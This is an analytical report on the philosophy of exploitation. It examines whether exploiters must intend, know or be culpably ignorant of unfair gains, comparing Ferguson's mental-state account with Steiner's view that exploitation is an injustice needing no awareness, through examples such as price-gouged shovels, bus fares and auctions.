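# Exploitation without intent and structural accounts of exploitation

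## What exploitation is, and where the exploiter's state of mind could matter

Exploiting someone usually means taking unfair advantage of them. People make this charge against factory owners who pay very low wages, drug companies that run trials on the poor, shops that raise prices after a storm, and sometimes a whole economic system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) adds that an exploiter uses another person's vulnerability for his own benefit. A vulnerability here can be any weakness in a person's situation or judgement that lets someone else get better terms from her.

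Hardly anyone objects to defining exploitation as taking unfair advantage, mostly because the definition leaves so much open. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* lists sixteen definitions from the academic literature that all fit the phrase "unfair advantage", but many of them conflict: some require that the victim be harmed, some require coercion, and others allow that a person can consent to a deal, benefit from it and still have a complaint. Experts still disagree. *What exploitation is* (Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that some think exploitation is about unfair outcomes, some think it is about power, and others stress disrespect or bad luck. They also disagree about whether exploiters must intend to exploit, or even know that they are doing so.

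### The person in the pit

In *Exploitation*, the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis (2018) starts from what he calls a platitude: A exploits B if and only if A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B.

The benefit distinguishes exploitation from other ways of mistreating people. An employer who refuses to hire a woman because of her race discriminates against her, but he does not exploit her because he gains nothing from her. The benefit also distinguishes exploitation from attempted exploitation. If A demands a million dollars to save a drowning child and then immediately withdraws the demand, Vrousalis thinks A has behaved exploitatively without exploiting anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, leaves open whether a sweatshop owner exploits his workers if he drives them ruthlessly for profit and then finds that nobody will buy what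 they made.

Taking advantage of someone accounts for most of what makes exploitation wrong, and Vrousalis tests this idea with an example. A finds B in a pit and could get her out with little effort or sacrifice, but he will do so only if she pays him a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract with him. She signs the contract. Vrousalis thinks that if anything is wrongful exploitation, this is.

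Neither harm nor lack of consent explains what A did wrong. B is better off than if he had walked past, since a bad job above ground is better than no way out of a pit. He also told her the terms, and she accepted them. Vrousalis gives a numerical example of the point about harm. Two people live off common land and get 5 units of goods each. One of them encloses the land, stops working and hires the other, who now produces an extra 96 units. The owner keeps 95 of these and the labourer gets 1, so they end up with 100 and 6. The labourer has gained, yet the arrangement looks exploitative, especially since an equal split would have given them 53 each. Saying that she is harmed because she gets less than an equal share requires explaining why the equal split is the right comparison, and that explanation has to come from fairness, rights or freedom from domination, not from harm alone.

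Philosophers spend much of their time on deals like these, in which both sides gain and both agree, because they are puzzling. When a person profits by fraud or violence, the fraud or violence already explains the wrong. Wenner and Gray (2026), in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, think this focus makes it easy to miss how large companies and research sponsors help shape the conditions in which people accept such deals. Theorists who write about sweatshops and about clinical trials in poorer countries tend to take the injustice of the surrounding world as given and ask what the parties owe each other in a single deal.

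### Snow shovels and fair prices

A more ordinary case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A blizzard hits a town, people rush to the hardware store, and the owner raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $30. A customer pays because the shovel is now worth more than $30 to her. Both sides gain again, and if the owner exploits her, it is because she has paid too much.

Her need alone does not make the deal exploitative. A surgeon who performs a life-saving operation for a reasonable fee exploits no one, even though the patient can hardly refuse. The terms must also be unfair, and it is hard to say what makes them so. A deal is not unfair just because one party takes most of the gains. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert values staying alive at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that about 99.9 per cent of the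 gains go to the hiker, so by that standard the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke used the going market price as the standard of fairness instead. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in a port with plenty, provided the buyers there could afford it. But the merchant could not charge one captain in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100, just because he knew the captain would have to pay. The shovel is a borderline case by Locke's standard, because it depends on whether $30 has become the price all over town. We can consider the exploiter's state of mind without settling this, by assuming that $30 is unfair.

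### When the word carries no reproach

No one thinks worse of a chess player for exploiting a weakness in his opponent's defence. Joel Feinberg described a driver in thick fog who follows the taillights of the car ahead, using the other driver for his own ends without making her worse off. Allen Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that even exploiting a person is not by definition wrong. On his account, a person exploits someone when he uses her, or something she can do, by taking advantage of one of her weaknesses. Wood treats it as a separate question why we usually find this shameful to do and degrading to undergo.

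In the neutral sense, a thing without a mind can exploit something, as a weed exploits a crack in the pavement. The dispute over intention is about the moral sense, in which calling a deal exploitative is a criticism of it. From here on, this report uses "exploitation" in the moral sense, and says "wrongful exploitation" where the two senses might be confused.

### Deals and structures

Transactional exploitation occurs in a particular transaction between identifiable parties, as in the pit example. Structural exploitation occurs through institutions and social positions, when the rules unfairly benefit one group to the detriment of another. Karl Marx thought capitalism was exploitative in this way, and some feminists have thought the same of traditional marriage.

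Structural injustice and exploitation by an individual can go together. An unjust economy may leave a worker with no good options, and a particular employer may then use that fact to pay her less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against confusing the claim that institutions make a group vulnerable with the different and less plausible claim that the institutions themselves profit. The gain normally goes to people or firms. Some structural theorists define exploitation without identifying an exploiter for each victim. On the definitions of the economist John Roemer and his successors, a worker counts as exploited if she performs more labour, over the whole economy, than went into the goods she consumes.

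People often conflate the question of whether an exploiter must have a particular state of mind with the question of whether there must be an exploiter at all. A shopkeeper who overcharges without realising it has no guilty thoughts, but she is a definite person who set the price and kept the money. Someone can consistently say that she exploits her customers and that a market as such exploits nobody. It would be inconsistent, though, to say that exploitation requires a particular state of mind but no exploiter, because a state of mind has to belong to someone.

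An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy complicates both questions. For a long period, many American women became schoolteachers because law, medicine and other professions excluded them, and society gained a supply of highly qualified teachers as a result. The entry suggests that this may have been exploitation, even if it was unintentional. It is not obvious whether the exploiter would be the school boards, the parents, or the professions that turned the women away, though those professions did not get the teachers.

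Vrousalis distinguishes force from coercion, though for another purpose. A person is forced to do something when she has no acceptable alternative, and the wind can force her, but only an agent can coerce her. Much of the disagreement about structural exploitation is about whether exploitation requires an agent, as coercion does, or can occur without one, as force can.

### From intention down to nothing

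A mental-state condition is a requirement that the exploiter intend, know, believe or culpably overlook something. In *Are we all exploiters?*, the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson (2020) works through these conditions from strongest to weakest, looking for a counterexample to each. The hardware store example can replace his cases if we change a few details about the owner. In every version, the customer pays $30, which is too much.

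A store owner who sees the snow, realizes that people have nowhere else to go, and profits from them by deliberately doubling the price of shovels for that purpose is clearly exploiting them. But a theorist who requires intention has to excuse people who knowingly gain unfairly while aiming at something else. For example, the owner might double all her prices that morning to make the business look grander to a chain that is thinking of buying it. She has no interest in the extra takings, but she foresees that people will overpay for shovels. In Ferguson's example, a company opens a shop in a region for strategic reasons and foresees that it will be able to pay the staff an unfair wage. The company is to blame for the unfair wages even though it did not open the shop to save on wages.

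Requiring knowledge would count both of these owners as exploiters. But knowledge is usually taken to need good grounds as well as a true belief, and a belief can be true by luck. Suppose an owner believes, for no good reason, that it is unfair to sell anything at a round price on a Tuesday, and she charges a customer $30 on a Tuesday anyway. The price is unfair, but for a reason that has never occurred to her. (In Ferguson's version, the item is an apple at $151 and the superstition concerns odd numbers.) She does not know that the price is unfair, because she has no good grounds for her belief. It would be odd to excuse her for that, so belief looks like a better condition than knowledge.

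In a variant of this case, the owner does not think she is overcharging anyone. When the assistant mentions that $30 seems steep, she assumes the wholesaler must have raised his prices too and doesn't open the invoice, though a minute's checking would have shown her that she was overcharging. This is culpable ignorance, not knowing something that one ought to have known. Ferguson thinks it is arguably less bad than acting knowingly, but bad enough to deserve blame.

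Nothing in the next owner's mind is open to criticism. She has been in the stockroom since before dawn and has not heard about the snow. Years ago she fell into the habit of marking up whatever sells quickly, and she has kept it because it makes money. By nine o'clock the shovels are selling quickly, so she raises the price. This happens because people need shovels and because such increases are profitable, although nobody in the store has noticed the need. This is an example of responsiveness, which in this report means that the terms a party offers change with the other party's vulnerability because the change is profitable, whether or not anyone is aware of the vulnerability.

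The last owner has charged $30 for a shovel for years, while most people buy theirs across the road for $15. The night before the storm, thieves empty the other shop. She does not know about the theft and has not changed her price, but in the morning the other shop's customers come to her and pay double. She gains and they lose because of an injustice in which she had no part. Anyone who thinks exploitation is nothing more than unjust gain must say that she exploits them.

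Meeting a stronger one of these conditions does not always mean meeting the weaker ones. The owner who wanted to impress the chain knew what would happen to her customers, but her price did not respond to the snow. A theorist can therefore say that responsiveness is sufficient for exploitation without saying that it is necessary.

### A wrong, and blame for it

Most readers will probably feel less sure of the charge the less aware the owner is. One reason may be that the charge contains two judgements, that the customer has suffered a wrong and that the owner deserves blame. Someone who leaves a restaurant in a stranger's coat because it looks identical to her own has taken what is not hers, and the stranger is entitled to have it back. Whether she deserves blame for taking it depends on how carefully she looked.

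Ferguson borrows two terms from criminal law to separate the act of exploitation from the exploiter's state of mind. The actus reus, or guilty act, is the unfair gain. The mens rea, or guilty mind, is the exploiter's failure to act on a reason to take less, or her negligence in not seeing that reason. The owner who unknowingly profits from the theft across the road has no guilty mind, though her customers may still have a complaint about what they paid. If someone tells her about the theft and she keeps the same price, ignorance no longer excuses her.

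Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether she had exploited anyone that morning. Someone who takes "exploiter" as an accusation will want a mental-state condition, so that the word never applies to blameless people, while someone who takes it as a description of an injustice will see no need for one. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it also affects how we can criticize markets and property rules. If exploitation requires a guilty mind, then a complaint against a market or a set of property rules has to be either a complaint against particular people or a complaint about some other kind of injustice.

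Philosophers have defended at least six positions on these questions. Ferguson holds that an exploiter gains unfairly and either believes that the gain wrongs the other party or is at fault for not realising that it does. Hillel Steiner (2017), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that people can exploit others without intending to, because exploitation is a form of injustice. Ferguson's *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) summarises Robert Goodin and Ruth Sample as holding that the stronger party need only fail to hold back in the face of the other's disadvantage, whatever its cause. Iris Marion Young treated exploitation as a form of oppression in which the ordinary working of social rules transfers the results of one group's labour to another. Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, defines it as domination for the sake of self-enrichment, "a dividend of servitude".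 Marxist writers trace it to the ownership of productive property and to market competition, which can push an employer to take advantage of workers whether or not he wants to.

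## The view that exploiters must know, or be at fault for not knowing

Ferguson argues for a mental-state condition on transactional exploitation by showing the problems with accounts that lack one. Many theorists hold that wrongfully exploiting someone is simply making an unfair deal with them. Ferguson calls their accounts purely distributive because they depend only on how much each side ends up with.

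### The bus fare

Most mornings Ferguson takes the bus to work on a return ticket. The ride's value to him depends on the weather and on whether he has a class to teach, but the fare stays the same. Suppose the ticket costs $5, carrying him costs the company $1, and a fair price splits the gains equally. On a wet day with a class to teach, the ride is worth $15 to him, so the fair fare is $8 and he underpays. On a fine day with no class, it is worth $6, so the fair fare is $3.50 and he overpays. The $5 fare is fair only on days when the ride is worth $9 to him. If every unfair deal is exploitation, he exploits the bus company on the wet day and it exploits him on the fine day.

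Perhaps this only shows that splitting the gains is a poor test of fairness. On a rival approach, a fair price is the one people would have agreed on in a just market, where nobody came to the bargain with less than their due. Ferguson finds this idea in Steiner and Roemer and, on a charitable reading, in Alan Wertheimer, who wrote an influential book on exploitation. But this approach, if anything, makes the problem worse, because most property has a theft or a conquest somewhere in its past, and most people's bargaining positions would be different if it didn't. Steven Walt made this complaint about Steiner's theory in 1984, accepting that exploitation exists but questioning whether it is everywhere.

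Ferguson thinks purely distributive accounts therefore face a scope problem. If nearly every purchase is exploitative, it is unclear why anyone would single out sweatshops, commercial surrogacy or price gouging. He admits that this alone might not worry everybody, because a wrong can be very common. Peter Singer has argued that well-off people act wrongly in giving so little to the poor, and it is no defence that almost all of them do it. But in Singer's case we know roughly who is rich and who is poor. With the bus fare, we can be confident that somebody gained unfairly this morning, but we have no idea whether it was the passenger or the company. It would be absurd to blame either, yet we normally blame exploiters. Ferguson calls this the blame problem.

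The scope problem seems the weaker of the two. A defender of the distributive view could say that most exploitation is trivial and that we reserve the word for serious cases. Ferguson replies that seriousness doesn't match which cases we call exploitative. Rag-pickers are usually poorer and more vulnerable than sweatshop workers, and it is not obvious that sweatshop workers fall further short of what they would earn in a just world. Still, sweatshops strike us as exploitative in a way that rag-picking does not. Ferguson may be right about this difference, but the exploiter's awareness is not the only possible explanation for it. A sweatshop has an owner who visibly profits from the workers, while a rag-picker may have no one in that position.

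The blame problem rests on the assumption that whoever exploits deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats this assumption, but Ferguson co-wrote the entry, so it is not independent support. Steiner rejects the assumption because he thinks exploitation is an injustice whatever the exploiter knows. Someone who agrees with him can consistently, if uncomfortably, say of the bus fare that one side exploited the other, that nobody is to blame, and that nobody can say which side it was.

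### What the exploiter has to believe

The right mental-state condition would deal with both problems. Ferguson looks for one strong enough to exclude the bus passenger but weak enough to include everyone who deserves the charge of exploitation.

Ferguson drops the requirement of intention because of a case he calls Regional Presence, in which a company opens a shop for strategic reasons and foresees that it will underpay the staff. Experiments complicate the example a little, since people often describe a harmful side effect as intentional if the person foresaw it. But Ferguson needs only the claim that the company deserves blame whether or not it underpays the staff intentionally, and that seems right.

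The Unfair Tuesdays case is a counterexample to the view that exploiters must know they are treating someone unfairly. A superstitious apple seller believes his price is unfair, and he is right, but only by luck, so he doesn't know it. He takes his customer's money anyway, and his silly theory of fairness doesn't excuse that.

The next option is to require only that the exploiter believe the deal is unfair. Ferguson objects with an imagined philosopher, the Domination Theorist, who thinks exploitation consists entirely in dominating people and has nothing to do with unfairness. The theorist believes that he dominates B and that doing business with her will exploit her, but he mistakenly believes the terms are fair, and he goes ahead with the deal. Ferguson thinks we can hardly deny that the theorist is a blameworthy exploiter, even though he doesn't believe the deal is unfair.

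Ferguson keeps the belief requirement but changes what the exploiter has to believe. It is enough that he believes his gain from the deal wrongs the other party, and he need not have the right explanation of why. The Domination Theorist, for example, believes that he is wronging B, and he is, though not for the reason he supposes. Without this change, the belief requirement might seem too strong as well, which would leave only the distributive view.

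The mention of gains matters to Ferguson because a person who believes that his gains wrong someone has a reason to take less, and the unfairness of the deal means that he really ought to. If he ignores this, he disrespects the person he is exploiting, which Ferguson counts as a second wrong on top of the unfair terms. It is less clear that the Domination Theorist holds this belief about his gains. If he thinks that having power over B wrongs her however much he pays, then he believes that the relationship wrongs her, not that his gains do. Ferguson moves from one belief to the other rather quickly. The case works best if the theorist objects to growing rich by domination, because then he thinks his gains are part of the wrong.

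Even this condition lets some people off too easily. Before the movements for emancipation gathered strength, some slaveholders may have believed in a natural hierarchy of races and so have believed that they did their slaves no wrong. Ferguson regards slavery as a paradigm of exploitation, and he adds a clause for people whose ignorance is their own fault. His final definition has two parts. A exploits B if and only if A gains unfairly from B and one of the following is also true:

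- (2w) A believes that the gains he receives in the deal wrong B.
- (2n) A is culpably unaware that those gains wrong B.

The second clause covers more cases than the example of slavery suggests. Ferguson takes the belief in (2w) to be one the exploiter is aware of at the time, not merely one he would admit to if asked. A factory manager who stopped thinking about wages years ago and signs the payroll out of habit may have no such belief in mind. If he is an exploiter, it will normally be because he should have been thinking about wages.

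The bus passenger satisfies neither clause. He may well accept that one side or the other gains unfairly on most mornings, but he has no particular reason to think that he is the one who gained today, and no amount of reasonable checking would tell him. An employer in a sweatshop has plenty of reason to think that the wages wrong his own workers. This is why Ferguson can answer no to the question in his title, *Are we all exploiters?*

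### The sincere slaveholder

An anonymous referee sent Ferguson a counterexample in which a slave owner believes that slavery is permissible but has doubts. He investigates conscientiously, but everything he can find to read is ideological and strengthens his false beliefs. He is unaware, through no fault of his own, that he wrongs the people he owns, so on Ferguson's definition he does not exploit them.

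Ferguson accepts this, at least in part. He holds that the owner's gain is still unfair and wrongs the slave, but is not exploitation. He adds that owners this innocent must have been extremely rare, and that slavery involves other terrible wrongs whether or not we call it exploitation.

In a hypothetical case, the owners of two neighbouring plantations take the same amount of work from the people they hold and give them the same food and punishments. One owner knows what he is doing, while the other is the referee's earnest reader, who has read widely and is not at fault for not knowing. According to Ferguson, only the people on the first plantation are exploited. The people on the second would find this hard to understand, since their owner's reading does not change how he treats them.

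Ferguson can reply that both groups have suffered the same unfair taking. His view allows us to say that the sincere owner must free the people he enslaves and pay them what he owes. It withholds only the word "exploitation" and the blame that goes with it, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. But his earlier use of slavery makes this reply harder to defend. He rejects a definition based on belief alone because it fails to count some slaveholders as exploiters. If slavery is a paradigm of exploitation because of what it does to the enslaved, then his revised definition has the same problem, though it leaves out fewer slaveholders. He has to say that slavery is a paradigm because slaveholders are blameworthy, and many people who call slavery exploitative are probably not thinking about the slaveholder's conscience at all.

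The innocent owner is rare, but a definition of exploitation should give the right answer in rare cases too. Still, his rarity gives us some reason to distrust our reaction to the example. A real owner would have seen people run away from him and would have had to use force to keep them. It is hard to picture a man who sees all this and is blameless for drawing no conclusion, so when we call him an exploiter, we may be assuming without noticing that he knew.

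Ferguson suspects that the objection also reflects a worry that, if ignorance prevents exploitation, people can escape the charge by arranging not to find out. A clothing company might, for example, tell its buyers never to ask what a supplier pays. Ferguson answers that most attempts to remain "epistemically benighted" will straightforwardly count as culpable ignorance. The company's rule makes little sense unless someone suspected what the buyers would hear. If a company did manage to proceed without knowing or being culpably ignorant, it would still have gained unfairly and wronged the workers.

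This answer deals well with people who keep themselves ignorant, but it is less convincing about people whom others have kept ignorant. The referee's slaveholder looked for evidence and found books that, we may suppose, other slaveholders had written or paid for. A group that profits from an unfair arrangement can produce enough propaganda to leave some of its younger members honestly mistaken, and on this view they will then collect the same profits without exploiting anyone. How many people the view excuses depends on what counts as culpable ignorance, and Ferguson gives no detailed test for that. On a strict test, ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to some moment when the person knowingly failed to inquire, which would excuse many more slaveholders than the few Ferguson has in mind.

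### Exploiters who gain nothing

The sincere slaveholder gains unfairly without a guilty mind. Conversely, someone can try to profit unfairly from others and gain nothing. Ferguson's definition requires an unfair gain, so this person has not exploited anybody, however bad his intentions.

An exploiter need not come out ahead overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who takes an unfair benefit and then runs into unforeseen costs has still exploited the person he took it from. A harder case is the sweatshop owner who finds that nobody will buy the shirts his workers made. Vrousalis's distinction between behaving exploitatively and actually exploiting someone suggests that the owner only attempted exploitation. But the owner's case is not very close to that of Vrousalis's would-be rescuer of a drowning child, who withdrew his demand and took nothing. The workers have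 already done the work, and it makes no difference to them whether the shirts sell. The owner is more like a thief who has still committed theft even though the painting he stole turns out to be a fake.

Anyone who measures fairness by the outcome will find it awkward to count the owner as an exploiter. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an hour of work is worth $10 to an employer, who pays $3 for it to a worker who could barely subsist on $2. The employer gains $7 and the worker gains $1. If the product then turns out to be worthless, the employer has lost $3 an hour and the worker is still $1 ahead, so by this measure the employer did badly. To say that he exploited her anyway, we have to judge the wage by what both of them could reasonably expect when they agreed on it. That seems sensible, but it means the unfairness lies in the terms he imposed rather than in what he gained.

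Another way to save the charge is to be less strict about what counts as a benefit. Ehring (2025), in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, distinguishes subjective from objective benefit. A person benefits subjectively from an interaction only if it helps to satisfy a goal or desire he has at the time. He benefits objectively only if it promotes his real interests, whatever those turn out to be. Ehring denies that wrongful exploitation requires an objective benefit. For example, an employer who underpays his staff to fund a gambling habit that is ruining him plainly exploits them, even though the money does his real interests no good.

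The case of the worthless shirts is harder, because the owner did not get what he most wanted either, which was a profit. He did get the shirts made quickly and cheaply, which he wanted as a means to the profit. If satisfying that lesser desire is enough, he benefited, and the workers were right to say that he exploited them. If only the profit counts, he didn't benefit in either sense, and dropping the objective requirement doesn't change the verdict.

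### Unfair deals and valid consent

*Are we all exploiters?* treats the unfair gain as a wrong in its own right, even when the exploiter has no guilty mind. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, casts doubt on that half of the account. He still assumes that an unfair deal is wrong unless something cancels the wrong, but he now argues that valid consent cancels it. On this view, a worker who understands that her wage is unfairly low and freely accepts it gives up her claim to a better one.

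In one argument, Ferguson describes an old smartwatch that he could have sold online for $75, which he considers a fair price. He thought of offering it to a neighbour for $20, but his partner said this seemed a little avaricious, so he gave the neighbour the watch for nothing. If he was free to sell it for $75 or give it away, it would be strange if he were not free to sell it for a price in between. Ferguson thinks that a person who may sell her labour at a fair wage or donate it is likewise free to sell it for a wage in between.

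A seller who accepts a low price as a favour to a neighbour would refuse a higher one, while a seller who accepts it because nobody offers more would gladly accept a higher one. Ferguson replies that the buyer often cannot see this difference. Two sellers might agree to the same price with the same apparent willingness, yet the buyer would wrong only one of them, because of how each would have answered a higher offer that he never made.

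Some philosophers think that rights protect people's interests and that people cannot sign away some of these rights. A worker cannot waive the minimum wage, for example. Ferguson responds that a fair job is better for the worker than an unfair one, but an unfair job is better for her than none. If her interests are strong enough to give her a right against the unfair job, they ought to give her a right against being left without a job too, and hardly anyone thinks that employers must hire everybody who would benefit. But a worker can gain from being unable to accept less, because an employer who would still make money at the fair wage may then have to offer it.

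Consent is not valid if it results from fraud, coercion, or pressure that ruins a person's ability to think the offer through. Ferguson understands coercion as a threat to do something impermissible. Unfair terms alone do not invalidate consent. He imagines a tenured academic who takes an underpaid side job to pay for her photography. She is in no hardship and understands the offer, so her employer does not wrong her. A rescuer who threatens to leave someone to die coerces that person if he has a duty to help, but an employer who has no duty to hire anyone can threaten to walk away without coercing anyone. Ferguson concludes that some, and probably many, of the standard examples of exploitation, including some sweatshops, are unfair without being wrong.

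This creates a problem for the earlier definition. Suppose a worker validly consents to an unfair wage and her employer feels guilty about it. He gains unfairly and believes that his gains wrong her, so he satisfies (2w), although on the later argument he does her no wrong. An employer who never thinks about it cannot satisfy (2n), because nobody can be culpably unaware of a wrong that does not exist. On this definition, then, only the employer who feels guilty is an exploiter. Ferguson could avoid this result by requiring that the gains actually wrong the other party. He leaves open whether we should call the remaining cases permissible exploitation or just unfair deals.

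Valid consent also explains some of the cases that the mental-state condition was meant to explain. The bus passenger and the bus company both agree to the fare, so neither wrongs the other, and this explanation doesn't depend on what either of them knew. An article on the website of the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, presents a definition adapted from Wilkinson that uses consent in this way. A person is exploited if her consent to a deal is in some way defective and she gets an unfairly low benefit from it, bears an unfairly high cost, or risks either. The definition doesn't mention the other party's state of mind.

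The two approaches still disagree about innocent beneficiaries. Suppose a recruiter lies to a worker about her pay, and the factory owner, who took reasonable care in choosing the recruiter, knows nothing about it. The worker's consent is invalid, and the owner's unfair gain wrongs her. On Wilkinson's definition, the owner exploits her from her first day at work, whereas on Ferguson's he does so only once he realises that he is wronging her or is at fault for not realising it.

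## The view that exploitation is an injustice and needs no awareness

Steiner thinks that an exploiter can be as ignorant as the factory owner who knew nothing about his recruiter's lie. Exploitation, for him, is a kind of injustice, and people can treat each other unjustly without meaning to. According to spiked's *An impoverished discussion about exploitation* (2014), a hostile report of a London debate, he said that exploitation occurs any time you get less from a mutual exchange than you would have got "in a completely just world". (John Roemer makes a similar comparison for whole groups of people.)

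This is a theory of transactional exploitation, although the injustice that makes a deal exploitative may have happened long before it and involved other people. Both sides must also enter the deal willingly and for their own benefit. A thief who takes your wallet robs you rather than exploits you, because he gives you nothing for it. A bad bargain is not enough to make a deal exploitative either. In his doctoral thesis, *The Paradox of Exploitation*, Ferguson (2013) gives the example of a guest who pays $1,000 for a charity dinner worth $30, and so gives away $970. An exploited person does not mean to make a gift, and accepts poor terms because an earlier injustice has left her without better ones.

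### Two auctions

In one of Steiner's examples, Red buys something at an auction for $75. Another bidder would have offered $100 if a thief had not robbed him. The seller therefore gets $25 less, and Steiner counts that $25 as Red's exploitative gain, even though Red has robbed nobody and may know nothing about the thief.

In another version the thief robs the seller. Before the theft she would not have sold for less than $90, but now she needs money and will accept $70. Red again pays $75 and gains $15, because without the theft he would have paid at least $90. This version is closer to a labour market, where a worker who has lost her savings may accept a wage she would once have turned down.

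The buyer's gain need not equal the seller's loss. In Ferguson's adaptation, a car is worth $800 to one bidder and $1,000 to another, and bids rise in steps of $10. A thief steals the second bidder's wallet, so the first bidder buys the car for $600. Without the theft, the seller would have received at least $810, so she has lost at least $210. The buyer has gained only $200, since he would otherwise have dropped out at $800. Steiner's account requires only that the theft left the buyer better off and the seller worse off.

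One such gain can lead to others, so a single theft can make exploiters of a series of people who never hear of it. Suppose the seller in the first auction, who is now $25 poorer than she should be, then bids for a desk. She would have paid $120, but she can't go above $95, and someone else gets the desk for $100. She is now in the position of the robbed bidder. The desk's seller receives $20 less than he would have, so he will have $20 less to spend at the next sale.

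### Is an unfair deal an unjust one?

Steiner's argument that these buyers exploit people whatever their intentions has four steps:

1. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, so exploitation is unfair.
2. Unfairness is the same thing as injustice, so exploitation is an injustice.
3. Whether an act is unjust does not depend on the motive or intention behind it.
4. People can therefore exploit others without intending to.

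The conclusion mentions only intention, but Red doesn't know about the theft either, and the same reasoning covers his ignorance.

Steiner equates unfairness with injustice, but the political philosopher John Rawls thought they were different concepts. Rawls suggested in 1958 that we tend to call a practice unfair when people can choose whether to take part in it, as in games and business competition, and unjust when they have no choice, as in slavery. On that usage, a voluntary sale might be unfair without being unjust, and we could not infer from the nature of injustice whether exploiters need to know what they are doing.

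Steiner's view seems right about the auctions, because a theft lies behind each of them and everyone agrees that theft is unjust. It is less convincing about small unfairnesses that violate nobody's rights. A man who never buys his round of drinks is unfair to his friends, but it would be an exaggeration to say that he violates their rights. If some exploitation is like this, it isn't an injustice in Steiner's sense.

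### Kant's shopkeeper

The claim that motives don't matter to justice comes from Immanuel Kant, who separated justice from virtue. Justice concerns people's outward acts towards one another and may be enforced, while virtue concerns their reasons for acting, which nobody can force on them. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child who wouldn't notice being overcharged, because honesty is good for business. He deserves no particular moral credit, but he does the child no injustice. Steiner applies the same principle to exploitation, arguing that if the shopkeeper's selfish motive doesn't make his fair price unjust, then someone who charges an unjust price does an injustice even when their motive is innocent.

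Bufacchi (2012), in *The injustice of exploitation*, disagrees and argues that motives help to determine whether exploitation is unjust. The two motives he has in mind are the desire to make money from an unequal exchange and the desire to insult or degrade someone in order to identify with power. Red may have the first, since everyone at an auction hopes to pay less than the thing is worth to them. But if the exploiter has to want to profit from the inequality itself, Red is innocent, because he does not know that the exchange is unequal.

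A further problem is that some kinds of injustice require a state of mind, even if injustice in general does not. A seller who says his car is in good order when he knows it isn't commits fraud. If he believes what he says, he has only made a mistake. Exploitation might be like fraud in this respect. Steiner could reply that the buyer should get her money back either way, so the seller's knowledge affects only how much we blame him. But it also affects whether we call his act fraud, and the dispute about Red is over whether to call Red's act exploitation.

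The phrase "taking advantage" may imply a state of mind. Suppose a shop's till applies a discount that a customer hasn't noticed. She benefits from the discount, but it would be odd to say that she took advantage of it. Steiner's first step relies on the word "unfair", not on "taking advantage".

Ferguson considers other meanings of "taking advantage". The political theorist Jon Elster thinks that we take advantage of someone whenever we make a deal that leaves both of us better off, but then the phrase adds nothing to the charge of unfairness. A stricter reading is that A takes advantage of B only if they would not have dealt with each other without the injustice. Ferguson rejects this with the example of a woman who earns $40 an hour in her main job and does occasional work for A at $10. When an injustice costs her the main job, A sees that she is desperate and cuts her pay to $5. He surely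 takes advantage of her, although she would have worked for him even without the injustice.

In the thesis, Ferguson concludes that A must truly believe that he is profiting from an unjust deal. This requirement is stricter than his later definition, since it excuses even people whose ignorance is their own fault. The example doesn't quite establish the requirement, because A both knows that the woman is desperate and cuts her pay. The pay cut might be enough to make him an exploiter even if he didn't know why she would accept it.

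### Buying a stolen bicycle

Steiner compares the innocent exploiter to someone who possesses stolen goods without knowing it. A woman might buy a second-hand bicycle from a respectable shop, ask where it came from and keep the receipt, without learning that a thief sold it to the shop. The true owner suffers an injustice as long as she has his bicycle, but she is not culpable. She would be culpable if she had ignored a suspiciously low price, and more so if she had known about the theft, but the bicycle would be his in every case. In the same way, Steiner thinks awareness affects how much blame an exploiter deserves, but not whether he is an exploiter.

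Ferguson accepts that an innocent buyer of stolen goods does nothing wrong, though she acquires new obligations once she learns where they came from. But he thinks that this creates a puzzle about exploitation, because the following claims cannot all be true:

- People can exploit others through no fault of their own.
- Exploitation is always wrong.
- Whenever someone has acted wrongly, somebody is morally responsible for it.
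- People are responsible only for what they do intentionally or in culpable ignorance.

Holding the original thief responsible for negligence doesn't always solve the problem, though thieves can often expect the harm to spread. Ferguson imagines two men alone on a desert island. One is dying, and the other steals his wallet, with good reason to think the theft will never affect anybody else. Then a ship rescues them, the victim recovers, and months later he cannot bid for a car because his money is gone. The car sells cheaply, and neither the thief nor the buyer is at fault for the seller's loss.

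Ferguson's solution is that exploitation like this is morally bad without being wrong, as when lightning burns down a house. This makes Steiner's theory consistent, but we can no longer tell from the fact that someone is an exploiter whether he acted wrongly, and Ferguson regards the theory as incomplete for that reason. "Bad" also seems too weak for the seller's complaint, because she has less money than she should as a result of a crime, while lightning does a homeowner no injustice.

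The comparison with stolen goods is a good reason to think that an injustice can exist without any fault in the person who benefits, but a weaker reason to think that Red's purchase is such an injustice. The bicycle belongs to someone else, who can ask for it back. The seller at the auction never owned the missing $25, and Red paid her with his own money. She may have a claim against somebody for the difference, but that could be the thief. What an innocent beneficiary owes is a separate question about restitution.

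### If nearly every exchange is exploitative

In *Comment on Steiner's liberal theory of exploitation*, Walt (1984) objected that Steiner finds exploitation everywhere. Most property has a rights violation in its history, he argued, so if a violation invalidates every later title, nearly all unequal exchanges are exploitative. Ferguson's scope problem is a later version of this objection.

On Steiner's theory, the injustice has to change the deal in one party's favour, so a tainted title is not enough. If the robbed bidder would have offered only $60, the theft would have made no difference to what Red paid, and Red would have exploited nobody. But this requirement doesn't help Steiner much, because prices depend on what everybody can afford, and centuries of theft must have shifted nearly all prices a little.

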